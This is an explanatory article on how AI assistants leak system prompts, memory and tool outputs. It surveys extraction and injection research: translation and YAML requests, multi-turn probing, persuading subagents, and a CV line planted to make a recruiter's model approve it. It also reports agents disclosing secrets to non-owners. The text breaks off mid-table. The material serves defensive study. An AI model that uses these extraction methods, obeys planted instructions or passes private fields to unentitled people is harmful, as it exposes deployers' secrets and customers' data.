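# How AI assistants leak their context: hidden instructions, memory, chat histories and tool outputs sent in one payload

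## How a request to a language model is put together

An AI assistant is an ordinary computer program that gathers text, sends it to a language model and shows the user some of what comes back. The model only takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes more tokens to continue it. ChatGPT and the help window on a shop's website both work this way.

The program usually sends the model far more text than the user typed. This text begins with instructions, which users normally never see, from the deployer (the company or developer that built the application on the model). It may then include notes from past conversations, the whole current conversation, and records just retrieved from a company database. Together, these make up the context payload. The model can read all of the payload and may repeat any part of it in its output. If private text from the payload reaches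 a person or service with no right to it, the assistant has leaked its context. This can happen through a deliberate attack, or when a customer asks a harmless question and the answer reveals too much.

### Nothing carries over between requests

A language model keeps no record of a conversation between requests, even though the chat feels continuous to the user. The application therefore has to store the session (one conversation thread) and resend its messages each time the user writes. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who call the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless for this reason. The guide also mentions that the earlier replies in a session need not come from Claude. A developer can write them by hand, and the model will continue from them because the history is whatever text the application supplies.

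Providers can also store the conversation for a developer. OpenAI's guide to conversation state calls each text request "independent and stateless", but an application can refer to an earlier response or a stored conversation instead of sending the old messages again. Anthropic is testing a similar feature, a message thread that expires five minutes after its last request. With either feature, the model still has no memory, so the provider resends the earlier messages to it. OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens in a chain of responses as input. The provider also keeps a copy of the stored messages. OpenAI keeps a single response for 30 days by default, and a stored conversation has no such limit.

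OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, instead resends the whole conversation with every request. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that this is mainly to keep requests stateless and to serve customers who want OpenAI to retain none of their data.

### The parts of the payload, in order

Take the support assistant of an online shop. The shop is invented and the numbers are illustrative. A returning customer, some way into a conversation, types a question of 20 tokens about a late parcel. By the time the model writes its answer, the payload looks like this:

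| Part of the payload | Tokens | Who wrote the text |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 1,200 | The shop |
| Tool definitions | 2,500 | The shop's programmers |
| Entries from long-term memory | 800 | The assistant, in earlier sessions |
| Earlier messages | 6,000 | The customer and the model |
| Tool outputs | 4,000 | The shop's order system |
| New message | 20 | The customer |
| Total | 14,520 | |

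The customer's new question accounts for one token in 726.

The system prompt contains the deployer's instructions and comes at or near the start. The shop's version covers the assistant's tone, the returns policy and when the assistant may offer a refund. The name can mislead because in harmony, the text format for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the "system" message is for settings such as the date, and what most people call the system prompt goes into a "developer" message.

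Tool definitions come next. Each one gives the name, description and argument list of a function that the model can call through the application. The shop's tools include an order lookup that takes an order number. The exact position varies, with tools placed before the deployer's instructions in a Codex request and after them in harmony. Users normally see neither the tool definitions nor the instructions, but researchers have measured how readily models repeat hidden instructions when given the right prompt.

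Long-term memory is a store outside the model that keeps information between sessions. For each payload, the application picks a few entries from the store, a step that engineers call retrieval. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. Software converts the current input into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same for every stored entry, and takes the handful of entries whose numbers are closest to the input's. This calculation measures only closeness in meaning, so a question about a late parcel may bring up an entry about a birthday present that the customer once sent to a different address, because both concern deliveries. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, points out that a clean payload and properly authorized tool calls are enough to make a task safe only when there is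 no long-term store, because a store can bring back private or false text from an old session long after anyone was watching for it.

Then come the earlier messages, and these grow. Bolin concedes that the data Codex sends over a conversation increases with the square of its length. The reason is easy to work out. If the fixed parts of the payload take F tokens and every turn adds d more, request number n carries F + nd tokens, and N requests together carry

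NF + dN(N + 1)/2.

The first three parts of the shop's request come to 4,500 tokens. If each turn adds 1,000, ten turns send 100,000 tokens in total, although the conversation has produced only 10,000 tokens of new text. For privacy, how often a record is sent matters more than what the tokens cost. A sensitive record added in the first turn goes out with all ten requests, and the model can still draw on it in the tenth, when the customer is asking about gift cards. The history can grow only until the request fills the context window, the largest amount of text, in tokens, that a model can take in at once. Codex avoids reaching that limit by replacing a long history with a shorter stand-in.

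Applications also add text that nobody in the conversation wrote. Codex inserts a message giving the current folder and the type of command line on the user's computer. In Bolin's example, the folder's path contains his account name.

In the shop's case, tool outputs need the most attention. The order lookup returns the delivery date the customer wants. Because the shop's staff use the same lookup on their own screens, it also returns a fraud score, the price the shop paid its supplier, and a staff note about the customer. The application adds the whole record to the payload.

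### The loop around a tool call

A language model can only write text, so it cannot look anything up itself. To call a tool, it writes the name of a function and its arguments in an agreed format, and the application runs the function.

The shop's assistant needs two requests to answer the question about the parcel. The first contains 10,520 tokens, which is everything in the table except the tool outputs. The model responds with a call to the order lookup. The application runs the call against the order system, adds the call and its result to the payload, and sends everything again, now at 14,520 tokens plus the few in the call itself. The model then answers the customer. If it had called another tool instead, the cycle would have continued. Bolin notes that one turn can include hundreds of calls, though Gao and colleagues report that common software frameworks stop the loop after 5 to 20.

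In the design that Gao and colleagues describe for assistants with long-term memory, the application searches the memory store on every pass through the loop. From the second pass on, it uses the latest tool output as the search text. If the shop's staff note mentions an old complaint, the search can add a stored entry about that complaint to the payload, even though the customer never brought it up. At the end of each pass, the application saves the input and the model's action to memory, sometimes after summarizing them. The supplier's price, which entered through one lookup, may therefore still be in the store when the customer returns next month.

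### One sequence of tokens, with no walls inside

The model receives the parts listed in the table together, as one sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a software library for running models, explains that the application's list of messages is converted into this single sequence, in which special tokens mark where each speaker's words begin. These markers differ from model to model, even between two models built from the same base model. OpenAI's harmony guide shows a weather assistant's entire payload as one string, with the settings, the instructions, the tool definitions, the question, the tool call and the temperature reading one after another.

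The markers carry role labels such as system, user and tool, and developers train models to treat these labels as ranks. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the ranking a chain of command: when two instructions conflict, the model should side with the higher authority. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the policy an exact form, with the order system, developer, user, tool. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses. The instructions of role i allow some set of responses Cᵢ. Going down the ranks,

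Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains anything, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if it is empty.

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it. No response satisfies both, so the model should follow the system message and refuse.

Whether a model follows this policy depends on its training. Guo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini further on conflicts of this kind, while a second model invented new attacks as the first one improved. The share of cases in which the higher-ranked rule held rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on average over 16 tests. Against human testers who adapted their attempts as they went, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so roughly one attempt in eight still succeeded.

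Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped the same passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell, from a model's internal activity, which label each token was under. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. For text in the style of the model's own reasoning, the classifier gave an 85% probability that it was reasoning under the correct labels, 83% without labels, and 85% when the whole conversation was inside a user label, so style outweighed the label. This test used one model, gpt-oss-20b, but they report the same pattern in others. They also ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data. The success rate was 2% in the group of attempts where the model's confusion about roles was lowest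 and 70% in the group where it was highest.

Even if training closed the gap and a model followed the hierarchy every time, the shop would still lack access control, because the hierarchy ranks instructions and the supplier's price isn't an instruction. If the system prompt never mentions supplier prices, no instructions conflict, and an answer that includes the price is as acceptable as one that leaves it out. If the system prompt says "do not reveal supplier prices", the shop has added a few more tokens to the 14,520 and has to hope that the model follows them. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) puts the number of ranks at fewer than five, fixed during training. These ranks determine whose instructions take priority, but nothing in the sequence records who may read which information.

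If the shop gave each customer a database login that could read only delivery dates, a query for the fraud score from that login would produce an error. The database checks the login's permissions before it reads the column, so rewording the query would not reveal the score. The assistant's lookup, by contrast, runs under the shop's own login, which is allowed to read the score. The score is therefore already in the payload when the model begins to write, and no equally firm check controls what the model tells the customer.

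The lack of separation between the parts of a request also makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text from a user, document or tool that the model treats as an instruction, although its author has no authority to give one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. He compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no separate place for input, and David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be completely preventable.

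Sorting the text into instructions and data beforehand is also hard, because a message is not inherently either one, according to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026). In the paper's example, an email that a tool returns is plain information in one conversation, but in another the same words are a request to send project details outside the company, which the system prompt forbids.

### From private source to outside observer

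Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, trace private information through an assistant in a way that fits all these parts. The stages are source, selection, assembly, execution and observation, and the notation is

S → z → x → y → o.

S is the private source, z is the content the application selects from it, x is the assembled payload, y is the model's output, and o is the part of y that an outsider can see. In the shop example, S is the order database. The application selects a record by order number and takes every field, so z is the complete record, including the fraud score. The assembled payload x is 14,520 tokens long.

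The difference between y and o is easy to overlook. Models in the harmony format write into separate channels, one for reasoning and another for the user. OpenAI advises developers not to show users the reasoning channel because its text doesn't meet the same safety standards as the text written for them. The application is responsible for keeping the channels apart. If a programmer forwards both to the user, o also includes what the model wrote about the fraud score, even though the model and the payload haven't changed.

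Private content is exposed when it enters the payload and leaked when it reaches a person or service not entitled to it. If the model reads the complete order record and answers only that the parcel will arrive on Tuesday, the shop has exposed the fraud score but not leaked it. Huang and colleagues distinguish the two in their measurements by comparing the set of private items that the application selected with the set that an attacker could recover from the visible result. The second set can be much smaller, and it can include partial or paraphrased items. For example, a reply that describes the customer as a high fraud risk leaks the score without printing the number.

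Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who wants the content, but leakage can happen without one. A customer who asks in good faith why an order is on hold may get the fraud score as part of a helpful explanation. Prompt injection is one of several possible causes of leakage, and Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, warn against treating a successful injection as a successful leak. An assistant can obey a planted instruction without disclosing anything private.

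The content can reach people and systems other than the customer in the chat window. Other customers can receive it if the application mixes up stored memories, conversations or cached answers. Outside services receive whatever the model writes into the arguments of a tool call. Gao and colleagues mention a request for a medical appointment that sends the user's health conditions from memory to the clinic's system. The model provider receives the entire payload with every request, unless the deployer runs the model on its own machines. Staff may also read all of it later in logs. OpenAI's dashboard displays saved responses, and David C recommends logging enough to spot attacks, potentially including the model's full input and output. This is sound security advice, but it also creates another copy of the fraud score.

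Much of the research uses contextual integrity to decide whether a recipient should get a piece of information. On this view, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which the information was shared. The fraud score can properly go from the payment check to the employee who reviews the order, but not from that employee to the courier. A fixed list of secret fields would not be enough, because the courier needs the customer's home address and the supplier should not have it.

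## Extraction of hidden instructions and tool definitions

An application sends the same system prompt and tool definitions with every customer's requests. In the shop's payload, they take up 3,700 tokens. A customer who gets the model to repeat them once therefore also knows the instructions used in everyone else's conversations. Researchers call this system prompt extraction. The customer doesn't need to break into anything, because the text is already in the payload and the model's replies go straight to the customer.

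### What the instructions contain

Much of a system prompt is harmless guidance on tone and tasks, but deployers also include details that can help an attacker. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) 2025 list of common weaknesses in language model applications, describes what an outsider gains from each kind of content. A password or access key is the worst case because it also works outside the chat. An attacker who learns the type of database behind a tool knows which attacks to prepare. A stated limit, such as a bank's cap of $5,000 in transactions per day, shows which check to get around. The wording of a filter reveals what the model will refuse, and a description of user roles reveals which role is worth acquiring.

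Some of this information takes no technical skill to exploit. If the shop's prompt allows refunds under $30 without a photo of the damage, a customer who has read it knows to claim less than $30 to avoid sending one.

Together, the tool definitions list what the assistant can do in the shop's systems. That helps someone planning a prompt injection, since the planted text can name the right function.

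Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, tested how much a stolen prompt helps with later attacks. They tried to make a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o print a fixed phrase. A generic planted instruction worked 13% of the time, while one that included a reconstruction of the chatbot's system prompt worked 77% of the time. Part of this increase came from other differences in the wording of the two instructions, not from the contents of the prompt. Even the poorest reconstruction, which had almost none of the original's key terms, worked 41% of the time. The gap between 41% and 77% is therefore a better guide to what an accurate copy adds.

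### How outsiders get at the text

The simplest method is to ask the model for its hidden instructions or tool definitions. Attackers may add a reason, such as claiming to be the developer or an auditor with a deadline. Models are trained to refuse many such requests, so attackers also use prompts that don't look like requests for secrets.

One of these is to ask for the instructions in another form, such as a translation, a summary or a configuration file. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) tested this on seven mostly older models in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*. They wrote 80 system prompts containing confidential items and kept the 46 that the models protected when asked directly. They then asked for the same text in various formats and encodings, limited to those a model could produce correctly. A second model, gpt-oss-120b,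 judged each reply and counted any partial or paraphrased disclosure as a leak.

When the request was for YAML, a common format for configuration files, between 50% and 96% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Requests for Morse code never succeeded more than 20% of the time. Sahu and colleagues conclude that the disguise works because converting text into a configuration file looks like routine work, and the refusal training doesn't carry over to it. The results were also erratic. GPT-4.1 mini leaked in 96% of the YAML attempts but only 24% of those for JSON, another common data format. Adding a single word to a request could change the success rate substantially.

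Attackers can also extract the hidden text over several turns. They start with a question the model will readily answer, such as what topics it can discuss, and then ask for a little more each time. The model's earlier answers stay in the payload and make the next question look like a natural continuation. The attackers later combine what the model disclosed in each answer.

All these methods return the text through the chat. Instructions can also leak through the arguments of a tool call, and *ContextLeak* (2026) exploits this route with malicious tool descriptions.

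### How researchers score an extraction

A reported success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as success. The strictest measure is verbatim overlap. Nayan and colleagues distinguish an exact match, where the recovered text is identical to the original, from a substring match, where the complete original appears inside a longer reply. Looser versions count the words or word sequences that the two texts share.

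Word overlap can badly misjudge how accurate an extraction is. Li and colleagues give the example of an instruction to read the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and write a summary. A supposed extraction in which the agent must *refuse* to do each of these things scored 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a common overlap measure. A faithful version with different wording and layout scored 27.

Similarity of meaning is meant to solve this. It uses the same kind of number lists as memory retrieval and takes the cosine of the angle between those of the two texts:

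sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Texts with the same meaning should score close to 1. Lower scores are harder to interpret because any two system prompts resemble each other to some extent. In one of Li and colleagues' tests on a phone-controlling agent, an extraction scored 0.74 without recovering any of the original's key terms, which are the names, concepts and rules that make a prompt specific. They therefore also count how many of those terms are recovered, but this count doesn't reflect anything the attacker's software made up.

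A planted secret avoids most of these problems. The researcher puts a random string into the system prompt and checks whether it appears in a reply. Nobody has to judge what the reply means, and a model can't guess the string. But the test doesn't measure how much of the rest of the prompt an attacker could get.

### JustAsk and the check against known copies

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, built an AI agent that extracts system prompts autonomously. They began by asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to show the instructions for its main agent and for the subagents to which it hands tasks, so that they could compare them. The main agent complied immediately, but the subagents refused until the researchers had the main agent use persuasion techniques on them. The recovered instructions for five agents totalled 6,973 tokens, including 1,707 for the main agent.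 They included a rule that the agent for exploring files must never change any, and a list of operations that the agent for running commands must avoid.

The finished system, JustAsk, has 14 single-message techniques and 14 sequences for longer conversations, all written by the researchers. For each target it learns which of them to use. After N attempts, a technique that the agent has used n times, with an average success rate of r, gets the score

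r + √2 · √(ln N / n),

and the agent picks the technique with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for techniques it has rarely used. After ten attempts, a technique that has failed five times still scores 0.96, while one that has failed once scores 2.15, so the agent returns to the latter. It has 20 attempts per model.

Zheng and colleagues ran JustAsk on 41 commercial and open models in January 2026 and report extracting hidden instructions from all of them. For 33 models, one message asking the model to reflect on its own guidelines was enough. OpenAI's GPT models required the longest conversations, with 11 turns for GPT-5.2-Codex.

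The 100% figure needs care, however, because the researchers had no copy of the hidden instructions to compare with for most of the models. They checked instead whether a model gave similar answers when they repeated a technique and when they switched to another, and they counted an average similarity of at least 0.7 as success. At a threshold of 0.8, 73% of the models would have passed, and at 0.85, 46%. Consistent answers can also be inaccurate. In the paper's worked example, two answers reach a similarity of 0.89, but both just describe a helpful, honest assistant that declines harmful requests, which a model could write from its general training without any hidden prompt. Developers who reach a model through a programming interface normally supply the system prompt themselves, so some of the 41 models may have had little hidden text to reveal. Eleven of the models named the wrong company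 as their developer. Zheng and colleagues class 68% of the extractions as weak, meaning a basic identity and generic principles, and only 2% as verbatim.

The comparisons with known copies are much better evidence. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, and the version JustAsk recovered from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 with it, including details of the company's subscription plans. The prompt it recovered from one of Claude Code's subagents scored 0.94 against a copy that outsiders had obtained by taking apart the software that users install. Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI are open-source coding assistants, so anyone can read their prompts. JustAsk scored 0.87 on Gemini CLI but only 0.67 on Codex CLI. JustAsk can clearly recover the substance of a real product's instructions, but how much it recovers varies, even between products that do the same job.

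### One planted secret, 363 models

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reports the widest test, a game of capture the flag, which is a security exercise in which the attacker wins by obtaining a hidden string. The project, named Nevan, covered all 363 distinct text models that the marketplace OpenRouter offered on October 6, 2026. Each model received a short system prompt with a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it, "not in prose, not in poetry", nor through translation, riddles or games. The attacker was an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and steered by a human researcher. The software hid the code from the agent and showed it only whether an attempt had worked.

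The agent captured the code from 296 models, which is 82% of the catalog and 86% of the models that could answer. It failed with 50, and the other 17 could not answer, for example because they produced only audio.

Most of the captures were easy. A single request to translate the instructions into French worked on 116 models, even though the prompt explicitly forbade translation. A request to rewrite them in simpler English while keeping the code unchanged worked on 67 more. The agent tried French first and stopped testing a model once it had output its code, so the large number for French reflects that order. Including four models released later, 170 of 300 captures involved a language other than English.

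Then progress almost stopped. The agent worked alone for about five and a half hours and added 59 models. After that, the researcher steered it through roughly 2,700 conversations with the remaining models and got one more capture.

The 50 models that didn't leak the code include most of the newest models from the leading companies: every GPT-6 model in the catalog, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and Grok 4.6 and 4.7. Slightly older models from the same companies, such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5, leaked it, as did DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model that powered the attacker. The "eight in ten" figure counts every catalog entry equally, so GPT-3.5 Turbo and small models for role-playing games weigh as much as GPT-6 Astra. The figure is a fair warning to a deployer who picks a cheap model from the list, but it is little evidence of how often the strongest assistants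 leak.

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues caution that a capture shows only that a model revealed the code at least once, possibly after many attempts. A model with no recorded capture withstood only this agent's attempts, and the scoring ignored partial or encoded leaks. The code was a random string, and the project didn't test whether a model would protect meaningful data, such as a customer's card number, more carefully.

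### Long prompts and hidden output

Li and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. They collected 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity. The simplest were personas of about 100 tokens. Higher levels added output formats, tools, multi-step logic and safety rules, and the top level was real commercial prompts, some over 4,000 tokens long. An existing attack that simply asks for the instructions did worse as the prompts grew longer and more structured. It also did worse when the model wrote out its reasoning, tool calls and a final answer, but a script passed only the answer to the attacker.

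Both findings can be true because they concern different quantities. In Nevan, the attacker needed 16 characters from a prompt of a few sentences, saw complete replies, and could try one method after another until one worked. Li and colleagues used one fixed method and measured how much of the whole text came back. An assistant can easily fail the first test and do well on the second if it reveals the one password in its prompt but keeps most of the other 4,000 tokens hidden. Adaptation also affects how much an attack's results vary between models. In a comparison by Zheng and colleagues, a fixed catalog of attack messages fell from a similarity of 0.95 on the easiest of four models to 0.70 on the hardest, while the adaptive attack, JustAsk, fell only from 0.75 to 0.73.

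After showing that the old attack weakens, Li and colleagues built a stronger one, ExtraHerO. It starts from a template of what a system prompt usually contains and works through the sections one at a time. After each reply, one model identifies what is still missing from the section, and another writes the next question to get it. Later questions draw on the text recovered so far, so they fit the target's real job. If the target shows signs of inventing material, ExtraHerO changes its line of questioning.

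On the GPT-4o chatbot, ExtraHerO reached an average similarity of 75%, compared with 63% for the best of five older methods, and recovered 31% of the key terms, compared with 20%. In one of its better results, it reconstructed a warehouse inventory bot's prompt with all three of the bot's functions, the rule that triggers a reorder check below ten units, and the reply format. It also added duties that were not in the original, such as regulatory compliance.

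The harder test used six agents that operate phones, browsers or desktop computers. The attacker couldn't chat with them, so the researchers put their questions on a web page as visible text, where the agent read them and typed its answer. The older methods recovered none of the key terms in most cases. ExtraHerO recovered about a third of them on average, with 77% from one phone agent but only 4% from a web agent with very wordy tool descriptions. Hiding the output therefore makes extraction harder but doesn't prevent it, at least for agents built on GPT-4o, the only model in these tests. GPT-4o is also among the models that leaked the code in Nevan.

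### Rules against disclosure, and detectors

The obvious defense is to add a sentence telling the model not to reveal its instructions, and several of these studies measured how well that works. Zheng and colleagues compared a plain rule with a much longer text that described each type of attack and how to respond to it. Sahu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b rewrite loose confidentiality notes as numbered rules that override any user request.

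| Test | Added to the system prompt | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, four models | Plain rule | Similarity | 0.719 | 0.676 |
| Same | Description of attack types | Similarity | 0.719 | 0.587 |
| Li and colleagues, ExtraHerO on GPT-4o | Plain rule | Similarity | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Same | Plain rule | Key terms recovered | 50% | 15% |
| Sahu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini | Numbered rules | Leaks when asked for YAML | 96% | 63% |
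| Same, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Numbered rules | Leaks when asked for YAML | 61% | 4% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the plain rule does little (a 6.0% drop) and that describing the attacks does more (18.4%). For Claude Opus 4.5, the plain rule even made extraction slightly better. But Li and colleagues' results suggest that similarity understates the effect. In their test, the plain rule lowered similarity by only about a tenth, while the share of key terms the attacker recovered fell by more than two thirds. The attacker still got text that read like the system prompt, but most of the specific content was missing. Li and colleagues note that they didn't design ExtraHerO to get around such a rule, and an attacker who adapts would probably do better. In Nevan, every system prompt contained a strict rule, and 296 models broke it.

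Another approach monitors the user's messages and leaves the prompt unchanged. Nayan and colleagues built a detector, AdvGuard, that checks each message before it reaches the model. A small classifier first scores the message individually. AdvGuard then links it to the most similar earlier message in the session if the two are similar enough. Ordinary conversations produce mostly unlinked messages and small groups, whereas someone who keeps rephrasing the same request produces a large linked group. A statistical test identifies unusually large groups, and a neural network uses the pattern of links to decide whether to block the session.

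AdvGuard was tested on ordinary traffic mixed with messages from four attack methods, which made up about one message in ten. It caught between 91% and 100% of the attack messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary messages. PromptGuard and LLM Guard, two existing detectors that look at messages one at a time, caught only about 35% and 72% of the messages from the most adaptive attack. With AdvGuard in place, two adaptive attacks recovered an exact copy of the prompt in at most 1% of cases, compared with 73% to 95% without a defense.

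In practice, attacks are probably much rarer than one message in ten, which makes false alarms more important. If one message in 1,000 were an extraction attempt, a false-alarm rate of 3.4% would flag about 34,000 innocent messages in a million to catch 1,000 attacks. In several of the test mixtures the detector raised no false alarms at all, so their number would depend heavily on what a shop's customers usually write.

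The attacks that worked in Nevan would also test AdvGuard where it is weakest. AdvGuard analyzes linked messages only once a group has 30 of them, and at least 272 of Nevan's 300 captures took a single message. Against those, it would have to rely on its classifier, which by itself caught 95% or more of the attacks in one set of tests and 69% in another. All the test messages were in English, while more than half of the Nevan captures used another language. The victim models were small and old, and included GPT-2. AdvGuard also examines only one session at a time, so it isn't designed to catch an attacker who spreads questions over several accounts.

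### Whether a system prompt is a secret

OWASP says a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or used as a security control. If reading a banking assistant's prompt lets someone exceed a transaction limit, the application is at fault for relying on the model to enforce the limit. The bank's software should reject the transaction whatever the model writes. OWASP adds that even without a leak, users can work out many of the rules by watching what the assistant will and won't do.

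Some developers act on this view. xAI publishes Grok's prompt, and anyone can read the prompts of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in their source code. Many other developers have had their prompts extracted and published. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point to public collections of extracted prompts from more than 30 AI products, including the coding tools Cursor, Devin and Replit. They also cite a 2025 study by Ogundoyin and colleagues, which found that 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions) were vulnerable to extraction.

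Li and colleagues, by contrast, call the system prompt critical intellectual property. Their view is reasonable when a company's product consists mainly of careful instructions for a model that anyone can rent. A competitor who extracted the inventory bot's prompt would get its functions, decision rule and output format for the price of some queries. xAI gives up much less by publishing Grok's prompt, because rivals who copy it still don't have the model.

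There are also security arguments for secrecy. Zheng and colleagues regard extraction as reconnaissance, because an attacker who learns when the model makes exceptions knows which exception to claim. Sahu and colleagues mention deployments that hide a secret token in the prompt to detect prompt injection, and the token is useless once attackers know it. OWASP could correctly reply that the underlying weakness in both cases is that injection works at all, but no deployer can currently fix that, so hiding the prompt from attackers has some value in the meantime.

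The measurements favor OWASP's view that deployers should not rely on secrecy. Most models in the OpenRouter catalog revealed a code they were strictly instructed to protect, and the newest ones have withstood only one campaign by one attacking agent. Making instructions harder to copy is still worthwhile for a company, since a competitor who recovers a third of the key terms has a poor copy. Partial protection is no use for a password, which is short and works as soon as someone has it, so credentials belong outside the payload.

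## Back-end tool outputs that reach the user

A deployer writes the system prompt in advance and can check it for passwords before any customer uses the assistant. Tool outputs are harder to check because they arrive during the conversation and differ between customers. They also tend to hold more sensitive material, such as a shop's private notes on the customer.

### One order record in a long conversation

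The shop's order lookup returns twelve fields. The customer is allowed to see eight: the order number, items, amount paid, order status, delivery date, tracking number, delivery address and payment method. The four the customer isn't allowed to see are the supplier's name and price, the fraud score and the staff note. The question about the late parcel needs only the order status and delivery date, but the application copies all twelve fields into the payload.

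Even if the first answer gives only the delivery date, the application sends all twelve fields again with every later message unless it clears old tool outputs. Suppose fifteen messages later the customer asks why this order took three days to leave the warehouse when the last one left the same day. The staff note shows that an employee held the order for a manual check after it got a high fraud score, and the model may well offer that as the explanation. It can do so without calling the lookup again, so a safeguard that runs only during tool calls would miss the leak.

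*PrivDrift* (2026) tests how well a change of subject protects private text. The user mentions a secret early in a conversation, and several unrelated turns follow. Later messages ask for the secret directly, give a reason for asking or apply pressure. Three models leaked the secret in 38.7% to 54.6% of conversations, with 1,000 conversations per model. A model has less reason to withhold a secret from the person who supplied it, so these rates may not apply to a fraud score. They do show that a model can still repeat private text after the subject changes.

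### Error messages and debug output

A failed lookup can expose details of the back-end system. If the order database doesn't respond, the order system may return an error message written for programmers, with the server's internal address, the query it tried to run and a stack trace (a list of the functions that were running when the program failed). The application passes this message to the model so that it can correct its call or tell the customer that the lookup failed. If the customer asks what went wrong, the model may include the server's address in its explanation.

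Working tools can also return text that their developers never meant others to see. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 17,022 skills (add-on packages of instructions and code for AI agents) from a public marketplace. They ran the suspicious ones with fake credentials and reviewed the flagged cases by hand. They found 520 skills that leaked credentials, and attributed 437 to carelessness and the rest to malice. The careless skills had 1,371 problems, of which 1,007 (73.5%) involved credentials in printed logs, debug output or similar responses.

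Most of these came from print statements that developers had used for testing and forgotten to remove. In an ordinary program, the printed text appears only on the developer's screen or in a log. Agent software captures whatever a skill prints and adds it to the payload, where a user can ask for it. One skill for Google Workspace printed the tokens that give access to a user's account.

The 520 skills are only 3.1% of the sample. Many skills also run on the user's own computer, where the person asking may already own the credentials. But the shop's assistant uses the shop's credentials, so the same forgotten line could expose them to a stranger.

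### Access rights, surplus fields and the model's judgment

Some leaks happen because a tool can read data that the person asking shouldn't see. The shop's lookup runs under a login that can read every order. If a customer types a neighbor's order number, the lookup will return the neighbor's record unless the application first checks who placed the order. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a similar failure in an agent that managed its owner's mailbox. The researchers planted sensitive emails there and had someone other than the owner try to get them. The agent disclosed unredacted emails containing a Social Security number and a bank account number. When the non-owner asked it to check whether it had left anything out, it listed more. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025) tests whether business agents refuse when a user asks for another customer's contact details or orders.

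A tool can also return too much about the right customer. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, call the result data over-exposure and define it for data that an agent passes from one tool to another:

D_OE = (D_trans \ (D_nec ∪ D_int)) ∩ D_total.

D_total is everything the first tool returned, and D_trans is what the agent passed on. D_nec is what the task requires, and D_int is what the user meant to share. The over-exposed data, D_OE, is anything the agent passed on that the task didn't require and the user didn't mean to share. The same calculation works for a chat reply. If the shop's assistant gives the customer the delivery date and the fraud score from the twelve fields in D_total, D_OE contains only the fraud score.

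In an example from Lin and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a payment date and amount to an auditor. The tool that reads the file returns the full transaction record, and the agent's email includes the card number and its security code. In a test environment based on 6,675 real tools, Lin and colleagues found over-exposure, meaning that more data was sent than necessary, in 57% of the possible chains of tool calls and in 65% of all transmitted fields. A panel of language models decided which data was necessary. These rates cover data sent to outside recipients, so they don't show how often a chat assistant would tell its own user too much.

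Once surplus fields are in the payload, only the model's judgment keeps them out of the reply. That judgment can be difficult even when no single field reveals the secret. Suppose one lookup shows that the shop held an order for 48 hours, and another returns the shop's rule that it holds orders with a fraud score above 70. Neither result contains the customer's fraud score, but together they show that it was above 70. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tests for this with 1,000 harmless user tasks in which a sensitive conclusion follows only from combining several tool results.

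### The evaluation by Singapore and South Korea

In June 2026 the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea reported on leaks that occur without an attack. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) describes twelve scenarios, six designed by each institute. The agents' tasks included answering customers, processing refunds, preparing for new employees, moving code settings into a public repository and writing public help pages from internal records.

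Each institute built its own version of all twelve scenarios and ran three unnamed large models ten times on each. A fourth model played the user and, with separate instructions, scored the full record of each run, including the tool calls. It applied between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria per task, some for correctness and some for safe handling of data. A safety criterion counted only if the agent reached the step where it could leak data, such as sending an email.

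The results of the two institutes, added together, give these shares of completed runs:

| Model | Met every correctness criterion | Met every safety criterion | Met both |
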